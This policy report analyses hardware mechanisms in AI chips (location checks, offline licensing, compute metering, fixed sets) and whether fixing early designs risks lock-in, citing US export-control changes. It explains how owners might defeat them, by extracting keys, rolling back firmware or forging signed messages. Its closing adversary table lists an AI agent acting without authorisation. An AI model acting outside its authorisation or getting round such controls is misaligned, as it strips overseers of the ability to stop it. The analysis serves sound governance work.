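# The risk of fixing AI chip governance designs too early

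## What would be built into AI chips, and which parts are hard to change later?

Developers train and run large AI models on AI accelerators, processors that do very many multiplications at once. Most accelerators descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), and data centres link them together by the thousand. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, with Nvidia dominant in design and the Taiwanese firm TSMC in fabrication. The United States has restricted exports of the most capable accelerators to China since October 2022, but officials cannot reliably tell who holds a chip once it has left the country. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American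 Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, focuses on this problem.

Several groups have proposed using hardware to close that gap. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in an AI chip, or in associated hardware such as a network switch, that verifies or limits how people use the chip. It serves a governing regime, which may be a law, the terms of a licence or an international agreement. The mechanism's assurance is the fact it is meant to guarantee, such as which country a chip is in. How strong the guarantee has to be depends on the threat model, which describes who may try to defeat the mechanism and what access and resources they have. For example, a mechanism meant to stop a smuggler from reselling a few servers needs a different design from one meant to withstand a state laboratory that can take a chip apart.

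Critics of the proposals object to standardising or fabricating a first version (the earliest generation of a mechanism to sell in volume) before anyone knows the rules, the adversaries and the workloads. They say this would lock in poor choices. Proponents reply that updates can correct an early version and later chips can replace it.

The objection borrows its terms from economics. Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier choices as well as on the merits of the options. Lock-in means that a worse design stays in use because switching costs more than any single party would gain. The switching cost includes everything people spend or lose in moving from one design to another. For a chip, it depends largely on how deep in the hardware a choice is built.

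### The four functions

Location verification checks roughly where a chip is, to confirm that it is not in a country barred from having it. The check often measures how long the chip's signed replies take to reach servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server.

Under offline licensing, a chip stops or slows unless its owner periodically supplies a new signed licence. O'Gara and colleagues divide the scheme into a licence that permits a set amount of work, a meter that tracks the work done, and a throttle that restricts the chip when the allowance runs out. The scheme would assure a regulator that nobody can keep using a diverted chip without the licence issuer's consent.

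Compute metering is a tamper-resistant count of the calculations a chip performs. The chip signs the count with its own key, so a regulator can use it to check a developer's statement of how much computing went into a model. The meter could count clock cycles, energy use or memory transfers. Which of these tracks the activity a regulator cares about depends on how computing is divided among training, running finished models and other tasks, and on how operators carry out each one.

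A RAND working paper of January 2024 introduced the fixed set, a design that lets a chip exchange data at full speed only with a predetermined group of other chips. Training the largest models with current methods requires fast links among very many chips. A customer with several small groups joined by slow links could still do ordinary work, and the regulator would be assured of the size of the largest training cluster.

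These functions are at very different stages. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 mechanisms from the literature into four tiers: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. Software location checks are near-term, which means they need engineering work but no fundamental research. On-chip metering is one tier lower because no working prototype exists. A chip maker could fairly soon build remote checks on top of existing commercial security features, but a licensing scheme that can withstand a state that physically has the chip still needs research. Ansari rates networking limits inside the chip, including the fixed set, as speculative. This is a problem for arms-control-style agreements, because the mechanisms a treaty would rely on most, including metering, are among the least mature.

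Ansari reviewed papers and tested no hardware. The location rating draws mainly on *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that favours location verification, so the two findings are hardly independent. Estimates of the time needed also differ. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls ping-based location tracking highly feasible and allows two to four years for it. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a September 2025 news report in Transformer, gives an IAPS estimate of as little as six months.

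### From specification to data centre

A mechanism starts as a specification of what the chip should guarantee and against whom. Changing it at this stage takes little more than engineers' time. The threat model matters most here, because it determines how much of the chip's area and power the defences may take up. Ansari distinguishes commercial actors, who would mostly attack firmware and licence checks; well-resourced non-state groups, who might extract a key by measuring the chip's power use; and states, which can edit circuits with an ion beam, though not economically on thousands of chips. Ansari proposes that an attack should cost companies and non-state groups more than complying would, and that an attack by a state should leave detectable evidence.

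The next threshold is tape-out, when the final chip design goes to the factory. Changing a circuit after that requires another design and another production run. Most of the root of trust is fixed at tape-out. This is the small part of the chip that holds its secret keys and first boot code, and all the chip's other security checks depend on it. When the chip powers up, the boot code checks the maker's signature on the firmware, low-level software that the maker can usually update after sale. The chip can then produce an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement about its identity and the software it runs. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre accelerator, has all of these features. It also has a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter.

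Political choices can also be built into the hardware at this stage. In one licensing design that Ansari describes, the factory writes the licence issuer's public key into read-only memory. Suppose the issuer is an American agency and a later treaty gives its job to an international body. Chips already made would still accept only licences signed with the agency's private key, so the new body would need the agency's cooperation for as long as those chips ran.

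Each chip also receives its own secret key during manufacture. Once sold, it joins the installed base, meaning all the chips in use at a given time, usually measured by computing capacity. A chip generation is one new chip design and its variants, sold until the next design replaces it, so a mistake in the circuits goes into every unit of that generation unless the maker revises the design midway. Major architectural changes typically take two to three years, according to Transformer. Ansari repeats an estimate from the CNAS report *Secure, Governable Chips* that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to become widespread enough.

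In the data centre, changes start to burden customers. Operators have to open their firewalls to outside servers, and some deliberately keep their machines off the internet. Accelerators in large clusters also fail often enough that staff regularly replace them. O'Gara and colleagues see this as a particular difficulty for the fixed set, because someone must be able to admit a replacement chip without letting a cheat exploit the same process.

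### What can still change after sale

Delay-based location verification involves every layer of the system. A landmark server (a server at a known place) sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs a reply with its device key, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a one-way time of *t* seconds puts the chip at most 200,000 × *t* kilometres away.

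IAPS gives an example that uses a landmark in Osaka. A message from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds, so the data centre can be at most 933 km away, which rules out China. A message from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which raises the limit to 4,848 km, so China remains possible and an inspector has grounds to ask questions. These times are averages between ordinary data centres, not measurements on AI chips. The test can rule out China but can't prove that a chip is there, since congestion or a roundabout route would also slow the reply.

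| Layer, slowest to change first | In location verification | Who can change it | Effect on chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired logic and first boot code | Circuits and code that check the firmware's signature at start-up | The chip designer, at a new tape-out | None |
| Keys fused into the chip | The device key that signs each reply | The manufacturer, on new chips only | None; servers can stop trusting a stolen key, but the chip then loses its proof of identity |
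| Tamper-resistant enclosure | The barrier that keeps an owner from copying the device key | The chip or server maker, on new units | None without physical work on each unit |
| Updatable firmware | The attestation firmware that answers the challenge | The chip maker writes and signs it; the owner usually installs it | Can correct them, if owners install the update and cannot go back |
| Protocol and servers | The landmark servers and the distance threshold | Whoever runs the scheme, such as an agency or the chip maker | Immediate, for any chip whose firmware can already answer |
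| Wording of the standard or law | The legal definition of a covered chip, a barred country and adequate proof | A legislature, agency or standards body | Can change the owner's duties at once, but adds no new function to the chip |

The last two rows could be swapped, since an operator can change a distance threshold in an afternoon, while changing a statute or a treaty may take longer than a chip generation. Agency rules, however, change faster than chips. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records that the US government replaced the paragraphs defining a controlled chip in October 2023, a year after the first controls.

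Mistakes in the server layer mainly cost money. IAPS expected the scheme to need several dozen landmark servers at most, and to cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reported later IAPS figures of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. If the first estimate was badly low, the operator can rent more servers without changing any chips.

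The method for converting delays into distances is also easy to revise. In an undated implementation outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the landmarks ping one another, fit a curve that lies above about 95% of the observed points, and refit it regularly as networks change. It is equally easy to change who sends the requests. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, periodically ask exporters or owners to have their chips contact the nearest landmark.

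*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a minimal form of offline licensing that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update, possibly within a year, to existing chips with certain fairly common security features. But an owner who dislikes the new firmware may try to reinstall the old version, and only the hardware can reliably prevent that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the H100's protection against such a rollback is probably too weak. If so, offline licensing could require new chips.

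A weakness in the device key is worse, because every faster layer depends on the key. An owner who extracts it can load it into another machine in a permitted country and have that machine respond to the landmarks. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by measurable traits of its hardware instead. They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests. The more common answer is a better enclosure, which may be tamper-resistant, raising the cost of an attack beyond some attackers' budgets, or tamper-evident, so that an inspector can quickly see that someone has opened it. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on such defences concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and has to shed the heat. Ansari notes that if a cryptographic algorithm built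 into the circuits falls out of favour, the owner has to replace the hardware.

Designers have some freedom over which layer holds a given choice. With a strict fixed set, the maker writes the group's membership into the hardware during assembly. O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable cap instead, in which each chip checks the identity of its neighbours and enforces a numerical limit that a regulator can raise or lower by signed message. CNAS favours updatable limits because they avoid "locking in a particular approach for an entire generation of hardware". However, the signed message gives attackers a new target, since anyone who can forge or replay it can raise the cap.

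### Prototype, standard and mandate

Arguments about timing often run together three acts that commit people to very different degrees.

Engineers have already demonstrated location checks on H100s, using Google cloud servers as landmarks, but a prototype does not commit anyone to a design. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for such checks, cites working prototypes and Nvidia's remark that the software is "technically feasible to develop" to rebut trade associations that call the technology untested. Prototypes show that the protocol runs, but they settle less than the group suggests. They provide little evidence about the rate of false alarms across hundreds of thousands of chips, or about how the checks would hold up against an owner who is trying to cheat.

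A published standard is harder to change, because firms that design to it face switching costs if it changes. How much harder depends on what the standard specifies. Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a security certification defined by goals such as effective oversight and rule enforcement, and lists location checks, metering, fixed sets and offline licensing only as possible means. A chip maker could replace one means with another between generations and keep its certificate. A standard that specified key formats and messages would let one network of landmarks serve every company's chips, but it would also fix those details for everyone. O'Gara and colleagues warn against fitting mechanisms too closely to today's most common chips, because many companies now design their own.

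Groups also disagree about the order of steps. In July 2025, trade bodies asked Congress for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation. CNAS makes separate recommendations on research funding and standards, and warns that rushed implementation may force hard trade-offs between security and usability. It also considers country-level location checks ready to implement now.

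A design enters the installed base when it is fabricated or mandated at scale, and either can happen without the other. A legislature can require a result without choosing a circuit, as the Chip Security Act, a US bill from May 2025, would do for location. A company can also fabricate a design without any mandate. Nvidia put keys and attestation into the H100 for cloud customers who share machines with strangers, and according to a RAND analysis that Ansari quotes, these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". For location checks on chips of this kind, the layers that are slowest to change have therefore already been designed around a commercial threat model. A first version of the checks delivered only as firmware would add little that is hard to undo, but it would inherit every weakness in those keys.

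## Why might an early design become entrenched?

Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, argues in *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* (2024) that designers should first settle the threat model, then the assurances a regulator needs against the adversaries in that model, and only then the mechanism. Heim warns against advocating or implementing mechanisms before the first two steps are complete.

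Suppose a team starts with the attestation that an H100 can already produce. A signed reply can show that a device key is somewhere near a landmark server. The team tailors the assurance it offers to that fact, then chooses to defend against the adversaries this check would stop, mostly resellers who would never try to extract a key. Each step looks reasonable, but a treaty partner who wants to know whether a state laboratory is training a large model would learn very little, because the state may be able to extract keys and the check does not show what the chips compute.

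Choosing a design before defining its purpose can also produce too much security. A designer who starts with a sealed, tamper-resistant enclosure may impose extra cost and heat on every customer when the regulator only wanted to know which country a server was in. Advocacy can also fix a design too early, even if nobody has made a chip. If a campaign promises legislators a particular function, they may write it into a bill before engineers have worked out whom it would stop.

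All this explains why an early design might be wrong. For the mistake to matter much, the design also has to last.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the case against fixing a design early has five premises:

1. When designers settle the first version, nobody can describe the governing regime, the threat model and the workload mix well, so the design will probably fit them badly.
2. Some of the badly fitting choices lie in parts of the system that nobody can change cheaply after sale.
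3. Each further sale of the first version makes it more attractive to stay with that design, or more expensive to leave it.
4. The parties who could bring in a better design would not gain enough to cover the switching cost, and nobody compels them.
5. A feasible alternative, such as a later start or a more flexible first version, would have done better even after counting its own costs.

Conclusion: fixing the first version now would probably leave a worse mechanism in use for years, so governments and chip makers should hold off.

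The conclusion depends on all five premises, and their strength varies by mechanism. Country-level location checks are the least likely to fit poorly, since a regulator would want to know a chip's country under almost any export regime. Compute metering is much more likely to fit poorly because it depends on the workload mix. The premise about changes after sale applies to device keys but barely to landmark servers.

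Until a better mechanism arrives, factories will keep making chips without one, and those chips become entrenched too. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that replacing or retrofitting such chips gets harder as manufacturers produce more of them. A fair comparison is therefore between an early mechanism and some years without one, followed by a better design.

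### How an early lead grows

The premise that each sale strengthens the first design comes from work on increasing returns. A technology has increasing returns to adoption if it becomes more valuable to the next adopter as more people adopt it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models people choosing between technologies of this kind. In the model, small random events can decide which technology takes over. The winner is not necessarily the better technology, ordinary facts about supply and demand are not enough to predict it, and standard taxes or subsidies do not easily displace it. The earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), shows that the outcome can be inefficient even when every individual choice is rational.

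Suppose design A is worth 10 to a buyer and design B is worth 12, and each is worth 1 more for every earlier adopter of the same design, perhaps because more technicians know how to service it. If both go on sale on the same day, the first buyer chooses B, and B's lead grows with each sale. But if B needs two more years of engineering and A sells three units in the meantime, the fourth buyer can get 13 from A or 12 from B, and chooses A. For the fifth buyer, the values are 14 and 12, so buyers keep choosing A even though B is the better design.

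| Units of A already sold | Worth of A to the next buyer | Worth of B to the next buyer | Total subsidy needed to bring B level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 12 | 36 |
| 100 | 110 | 12 | 4,851 |

The last column shows the total subsidy a government would have to pay to turn buyers towards B. The government has to make up the difference for each buyer in turn until B has enough adopters to compete unaided. Once A has sold *k* units, for *k* of 2 or more, the subsidy is (*k* − 1)(*k* − 2)/2, which grows roughly with the square of A's sales. It rises from a trivial 1 after three sales to 4,851 after a hundred, which may be more than the government can afford.

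Forcing a switch may also be a bad idea. After three sales of A, every remaining buyer does better with A, because B improves no faster with each sale and never catches up, so a government that forced those buyers to switch would leave them worse off. The result changes if each adopter of B adds 2 instead of 1. The next four buyers would then get a total of 58 from A or 60 from B. The first of them would still lose 1 by choosing B, so nobody would go first without a subsidy or an order. Anyone who wants to replace an entrenched mechanism therefore needs evidence of how fast the alternative would improve with use, as well as evidence that it is the better design in theory.

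The best-known historical case is the QWERTY typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine to make the typebars clash less often, and how the arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. The layout had no commanding lead at the start of the 1880s, when the United States had little more than 5,000 machines that used it, and rival designs without typebars soon made the rearrangement unnecessary. Touch typing then appeared in the late 1880s, adapted from the start to Remington's keyboard. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

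David attributes QWERTY's dominance to three conditions. A keyboard was useful only with typists who knew it (technical interrelatedness), the cost of using the system fell as more people joined (economies of scale), and retraining typists was expensive (quasi-irreversibility of investment). Manufacturers could change their keyboards at little cost, so they built machines to suit the typists. In David's judgement, competition drove the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". The typists' skills were harder to change than the machines, which suggests that the part of a chip governance mechanism that is slowest to change may be outside the chip.

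Nuclear power is a closer parallel because its first large customer had unusual needs. Light-water reactors use ordinary water to cool the core and slow its neutrons. Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), argues that they dominate the market, despite a reputation as the inferior technology, mainly because the US Navy adopted them early and developed them heavily for submarines. By the time electricity companies began to order power stations, light-water reactors had a head start. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International also attributes the choice largely to factors outside the technology, and notes that gas-cooled reactors had seemed poised to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power.

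A navy and an electricity company want different things from a reactor, much as cloud customers and an export-control agency want different things from the H100's security features. Still, the history of reactors can't show how much was lost by favoring one type. Nobody built the rival types in comparable numbers, so nobody knows how good they would have become with the same investment.

### Channels of entrenchment in AI chips

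David's conditions could arise in AI chips in several ways. These are inferences from how companies make, certify and sell chips, since governance mechanisms in AI chips have hardly any history to observe.

Compatibility is the most direct reason. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of railway gauges, which become more valuable to a railway as more of the connecting railways use them. Chips that enforce a fixed set would create similar pressure. An operator who adds new chips to an old cluster needs both kinds to follow the same protocol, so the chipmaker has a reason to keep the old protocol despite its weaknesses. Location checks create much less of this pressure because each chip responds independently, and a landmark server can run old and new protocols side by side for as long as owners keep the older chips.

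A certificate can have the same effect even when compatibility is not a technical requirement. Suppose a laboratory approves a design after testing it against a fixed list of attacks. A maker that improves the circuit may have to repeat the tests and may miss a sales season while waiting. Customers will also have written software that installs the licences, reads the meter and raises an alarm when a check fails, and inspectors will have learned to read one kind of record. These investments resemble the typists' training because they belong to people who do not design chips and who gain little from a redesign. The effect is weaker under a goal-based certificate like the one Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook proposes.

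Legal definitions could entrench a design even where engineers would gladly drop it. If a statute defines adequate proof of location as a signed reply within a certain delay, a company with a better method still has to supply the signed reply, and would have little reason to pay for the better method as well. Exporters would also come to value the old definition as a known way to comply. Agencies can reduce this risk by keeping technical details in rules that they can revise.

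Suppliers may have the strongest motive to keep an early design. A company whose design becomes the approved one can earn money from patents, from the servers that issue licences, or from rivals' delay in matching it, so it has a reason to lobby for rules that describe its own product. Because Nvidia dominates AI chips, it can change most of the market in a single chip generation, which makes coordination among chip makers a smaller obstacle than it was for typewriters. But if Nvidia prefers the existing design, few others are in a position to introduce a new one.

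O'Gara and colleagues recommend adaptable mechanisms. These would help most with compatibility and certification, and less with a supplier's interest in keeping the old design, since a company can decline to use the flexibility its own chips offer.

### The objection: lasting choices are not always failures

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, argue that talk of lock-in runs together claims of very different strength. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

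- First-degree: an early choice has lasting effects, but no better choice was available. A factory that commits itself to one way of powering its machines may live with it for decades and have nothing to regret.
- Second-degree: people choose as well as anyone could at the time, and later information shows that another path would have been better. They regret the result, but they made no avoidable error.
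- Third-degree: people take or keep a worse path although someone knows of a better one and it is feasible to reach. This is the only degree that counts as a failure.

The test is whether the error is, or was, remediable. Liebowitz and Margolis count the cost of reaching the better outcome, including the cost of getting everyone to agree. If that cost exceeds the gain, staying put is the right decision, even if people wish they had started elsewhere. In the example of designs A and B, the fourth buyer is therefore right to choose A. The three early sales were a remediable error only if someone knew that B was coming and that waiting would have been worth the cost.

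Liebowitz and Margolis consider third-degree path dependence, in which people make a remediable error, rare in markets. They explain why with a table from Arthur, in which the first adopter gets 10 from one technology and 4 from the other, but the second technology's value rises faster with adoption. On one reading of the table, the second becomes the better choice for everybody once there are more than thirty adopters. If everyone knows the table and expects a large market, they can all choose the second technology. If nobody knows it, choosing the first is bad luck, not a remediable error. A remediable error requires three things at once: somebody knows which technology is better, most adopters see only their own immediate payoff, and the person who knows fails to profit from bringing them together. The owner of the better technology could avoid that failure by, for example, subsidising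 the first adopters and recovering the money from later ones.

Their main evidence is the video recorder market, where Sony's early lead did not protect it once customers could buy something they plainly preferred. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had a near-monopoly in the American market for almost two years. Rival VHS machines reached American shops in the summer of 1977 with up to four hours of recording time, twice what Betamax then offered. By mid-1979, VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one.

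The keyboard case is also disputed. Liebowitz and Margolis say that their own earlier study of its history undermines David's account, and Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, concludes that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to the needs of their users. David did not concede, and in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997) he calls the three-degree scheme of limited use for studying history and misleading for policy. Critics of early chip mechanisms can therefore argue that lock-in could happen, but they have few undisputed cases in which it did.

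However, the market remedies that Liebowitz and Margolis describe would work less well for governance mechanisms. A household that bought a VHS recorder benefited from the longer recording time, but a data centre that buys a more secure meter pays more for its chips while the benefit goes to a regulator, a treaty partner or the public. The inventor of a better meter therefore can't recover the cost of developing it from customers unless a government pays or requires them to buy it.

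Governments, unlike typewriter makers, can order everyone to switch by a certain date. But they may not use that power, and Liebowitz and Margolis caution that problems private action cannot remedy may have no other remedy either. Some governments may not even want switching to be easy. The paper cites the economist Oliver Williamson's observation that people sometimes deliberately make redistributive arrangements hard to change, to hold the parties to a political bargain. Two states that distrust each other might want a chip governance mechanism that is hard to change for the same reason.

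### Which degree would a chip governance error be?

Whether an entrenched design does harm, and how far its designers are to blame, depends on the choice they made. A choice between two equally secure message formats could last for decades and do no harm. A new way of training large models over slow links could make the fixed set useless, and if designers could not have foreseen it, their error would be second-degree. They would have some excuse for misjudging the workload mix, but less for building a limit that nobody could adjust, because O'Gara and colleagues had already described an adjustable one.

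Fusing a single agency's licence key into every chip looks more like a third-degree error, because anyone can foresee before tape-out that the issuer might change. A maker could probably design the chip to accept a signed message from the current issuer naming its successor, although an attacker who learned to forge that message could take over the licensing system. Fusing the key would be an avoidable mistake if the loss of flexibility outweighed the added security risk and engineering work.

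Designers who have read Heim's warning can hardly be surprised if an early mechanism fits badly, but they still would not know which fault to expect. Liebowitz and Margolis count an error as third-degree only if there was a known alternative with greater expected benefits, and a general warning does not identify one. The warning is a reason to prefer parts that can be changed, but it does not establish whether any particular circuit is a mistake.

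To judge a real case, an investigator would want dated design reviews and security tests showing what the engineers knew before they sent the chip design to be manufactured. Estimates of the rejected options' chip area, power use and months of delay would show whether a better design was feasible. The investigator would also want to know who would have paid for a correction and who would have benefited. If a maker kept a known weakness because its largest customers refused to retest their software, that would be a failure only if the correction was worth more than the retesting would have cost.

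Some critics would add that more research would have exposed the flaw in time. Liebowitz and Margolis set such claims aside as "hypothetical path dependence", since nobody can know what research that was never done would have found. That seems too strict for chips. If a few weeks of routine attacks break the finished chip, the same attacks would probably have broken a prototype.

The degree can also change with time. A fault that nobody could have known about before the first tape-out may become remediable once engineers have found it and are designing the next chip generation. If the maker then corrects it, the early choice did limited damage. If the fault remains in the new generation even though correcting it was feasible and worth the cost, that would be much stronger evidence of lock-in than any flaw in the first version. Researchers can apply the same test to earlier hardware controls,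 such as Intel's SGX, that have already been through several generations.

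## How much have the rules, the adversaries and the workloads changed since the first proposals?

Critics of an early first version argue that nobody can yet describe the governing regime, the threat model and the workload mix. The first detailed designs date from January 2024, so there are now almost three years of events to test that claim against. If a mechanism from 2024 would still do a job that somebody wants done, its designers knew more than the critics suppose. The critics have a point if that job has disappeared or if a new one has appeared that the mechanism cannot do.

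### Chips designed to earn an exemption

The RAND working paper of January 2024 had a narrow purpose. Its subtitle, as recorded in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, refers to technical solutions that would exempt items from two categories on the US export control list, 3A090 (advanced chips) and 4A090 (computers built around them). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had asked the public for such solutions in October 2023. One reply, Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*, welcomed the request.

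RAND proposed offline licensing and the fixed set. In RAND's version of offline licensing, as Ansari describes it, a GPU would drop to 1% of its performance when its licence expired. Under the proposal, a chip maker would accept a limit on its product in return for being allowed to sell to customers whom the export rules would otherwise exclude. How much the maker gains depends on how strict those rules are, and the US government has changed them repeatedly.

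| Date | Change in US rules | Effect on the case for the 2024 designs |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts exports of advanced chips to China | Creates the restrictions that an exempt chip would escape |
| October 2023 | BIS redraws category 3A090 and asks for technical solutions that might justify an exemption | Gives offline licensing and the fixed set their original job |
| January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system in tiers | Would make an exemption valuable in many more countries |
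| April 2025 | The government starts to require licences for Nvidia's H20, a slower chip made for China | Closes a market to a chip that had complied with the earlier limits |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Removes most of the extra value of an exemption |
| July 2025 | Nvidia says officials have assured it of H20 licences | Promises sales to China without any new hardware function |
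| December 2025 | The administration agrees to let Nvidia sell the faster H200 to approved Chinese customers | Ties permission to the buyer's identity |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access, adds licence requirements for five countries and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Makes an exemption more valuable again, and adds a task that neither design performs |

Rules can change after a chip is finished. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the limits of October 2023, but the government restricted it about eighteen months later. A maker that had spent those months building a fixed set into a chip to satisfy the same limits could have had its chip restricted too.

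Permission to sell chips has not reliably led to sales either. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

Categories 3A090 and 4A090 have both lasted, though their contents have changed. When BIS revised 3A090 in October 2023, it also replaced a catch-all reference to equally powerful items with specific paragraphs in nine categories, according to the Federal Register. The AI Diffusion Rule expanded the controls on the main paragraphs of 3A090 and 4A090 and added a new category for the weights (the learned numerical values) of some advanced models. That new category is now gone, but 3A090 and 4A090 remain in the rule of November 2026, according to the law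 firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An engineer who designed a chip in 2024 to qualify for an exemption from 3A090 would still know which category to look up, but could not have predicted how useful the exemption would be in any given year.

Some later proposals depended even more closely on a particular rule. The *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* tied its security certificate to the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders. Less trusted countries would have had a smaller allowance, and could have returned to the original limit of about 1,700 chips only if the additional chips were certified. BIS never enforced the rule, so certification never brought a larger allowance. A regulator could still attach the certificate's security goals to a different licence. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) had suggested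 a looser arrangement, in which the Commerce Department would grant export licences for different regions according to each device's security features. That idea still works after every change in the table because it needs only some kind of licensing system.

### From where a chip is to who uses it

After October 2023, exporters could not send advanced chips to a third country for a company headquartered in China. The rule did not say whether this covered renting out computing time. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips, and that Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips appeared free to rent them there. BIS had earlier advised that a provider of computing capacity fell outside the export rules because it ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government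 Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

In mid-November 2026 BIS issued an interim rule to close this route, effective 19 November. Its stated aim is to stop companies getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS 2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s.

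BIS also now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, though Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. Either way, an engineer who read the rule and the agency's guidance in 2024 would reasonably have concluded that the rules did not cover remote customers. This is strong evidence for the critics' premise, because even a designer who read the law carefully would have ended up with the wrong specification.

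The 2024 designs could miss a breach of the new rule. If a Malaysian data centre divided 768 H100s into 12 fixed sets of 64 and rented them all to one Chinese company, the company would exceed the computing threshold even though every chip stayed within its set. The fixed sets would prevent the customer from joining all 768 chips with fast links, but the threshold applies to total capacity, including capacity spread over several data centres that share workloads. A location check would not reveal the problem either, because the chips would be in Malaysia, where the exporter said they would be. The check would still show that nobody had moved them to China. BIS still wants to know this, and it cited the risk of diversion when it added licence requirements for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

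Offline licensing would adapt better, because the conditions for issuing a licence are set outside the chip. The issuer could ask to see the operator's customer records before each renewal. Periodic renewal also suits a rule that applies throughout a chip's life. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if the operator starts using them to serve restricted customers. A scheme from 2024 could therefore enforce this rule without new circuits, if someone can check who the customers are.

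A meter that counts operations would measure the wrong thing here, because the threshold refers to capacity. A company that rents 800 H100s for half a day would appear to exceed it, while one that rents 700 for a year stays below it despite being able to do more than 600 times as much computing. Metering has also lost one of its original uses. CNAS expected it to help developers prove the size of their training runs, and a White House order of October 2023 required them to report runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The EU AI Act still imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a meter could help developers prove the size of their runs to EU regulators instead. Ansari finds that regulators in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures.

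The new BIS rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, so an inspector may need to tell a recommender from a chatbot without reading a customer's code. The first designs hardly considered this task. According to Ansari, software classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Telling one AI product from another also requires a finer distinction than telling AI training from a climate simulation.

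The rules may change again soon. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties in Congress want to add stricter chip-export provisions to the year-end defence bill.

### Five adversaries

Laws specify whom a mechanism should constrain, but designers also have to judge how hard those people will try to defeat it. CNAS defines three contexts, which O'Gara and colleagues quote. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and strongly prefer not to be discovered. In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial context, they spend very large sums and do not care whether they are discovered.

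| Adversary | Closest CNAS context | Physical access to the chips | What the 2024 designs could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler | Minimally or covertly adversarial | Yes | Location checks can expose the diversion; licences can lower the resale value |
| State holding chips that it was not allowed to buy | Openly adversarial | Yes, for as long as it likes | Raise the cost of using each chip, unless the state finds an attack that works on all of them |
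| Treaty partner | Covertly adversarial | Yes, between inspections | Leave evidence of tampering for inspectors |
| Remote renter | Covertly adversarial, though it may have no need to attack the chip | No | Withhold licences from operators that serve restricted customers |
| AI agent acting without authorisation | None fits well | Usually none | Stop the chips, if people notice in time and control the licences |

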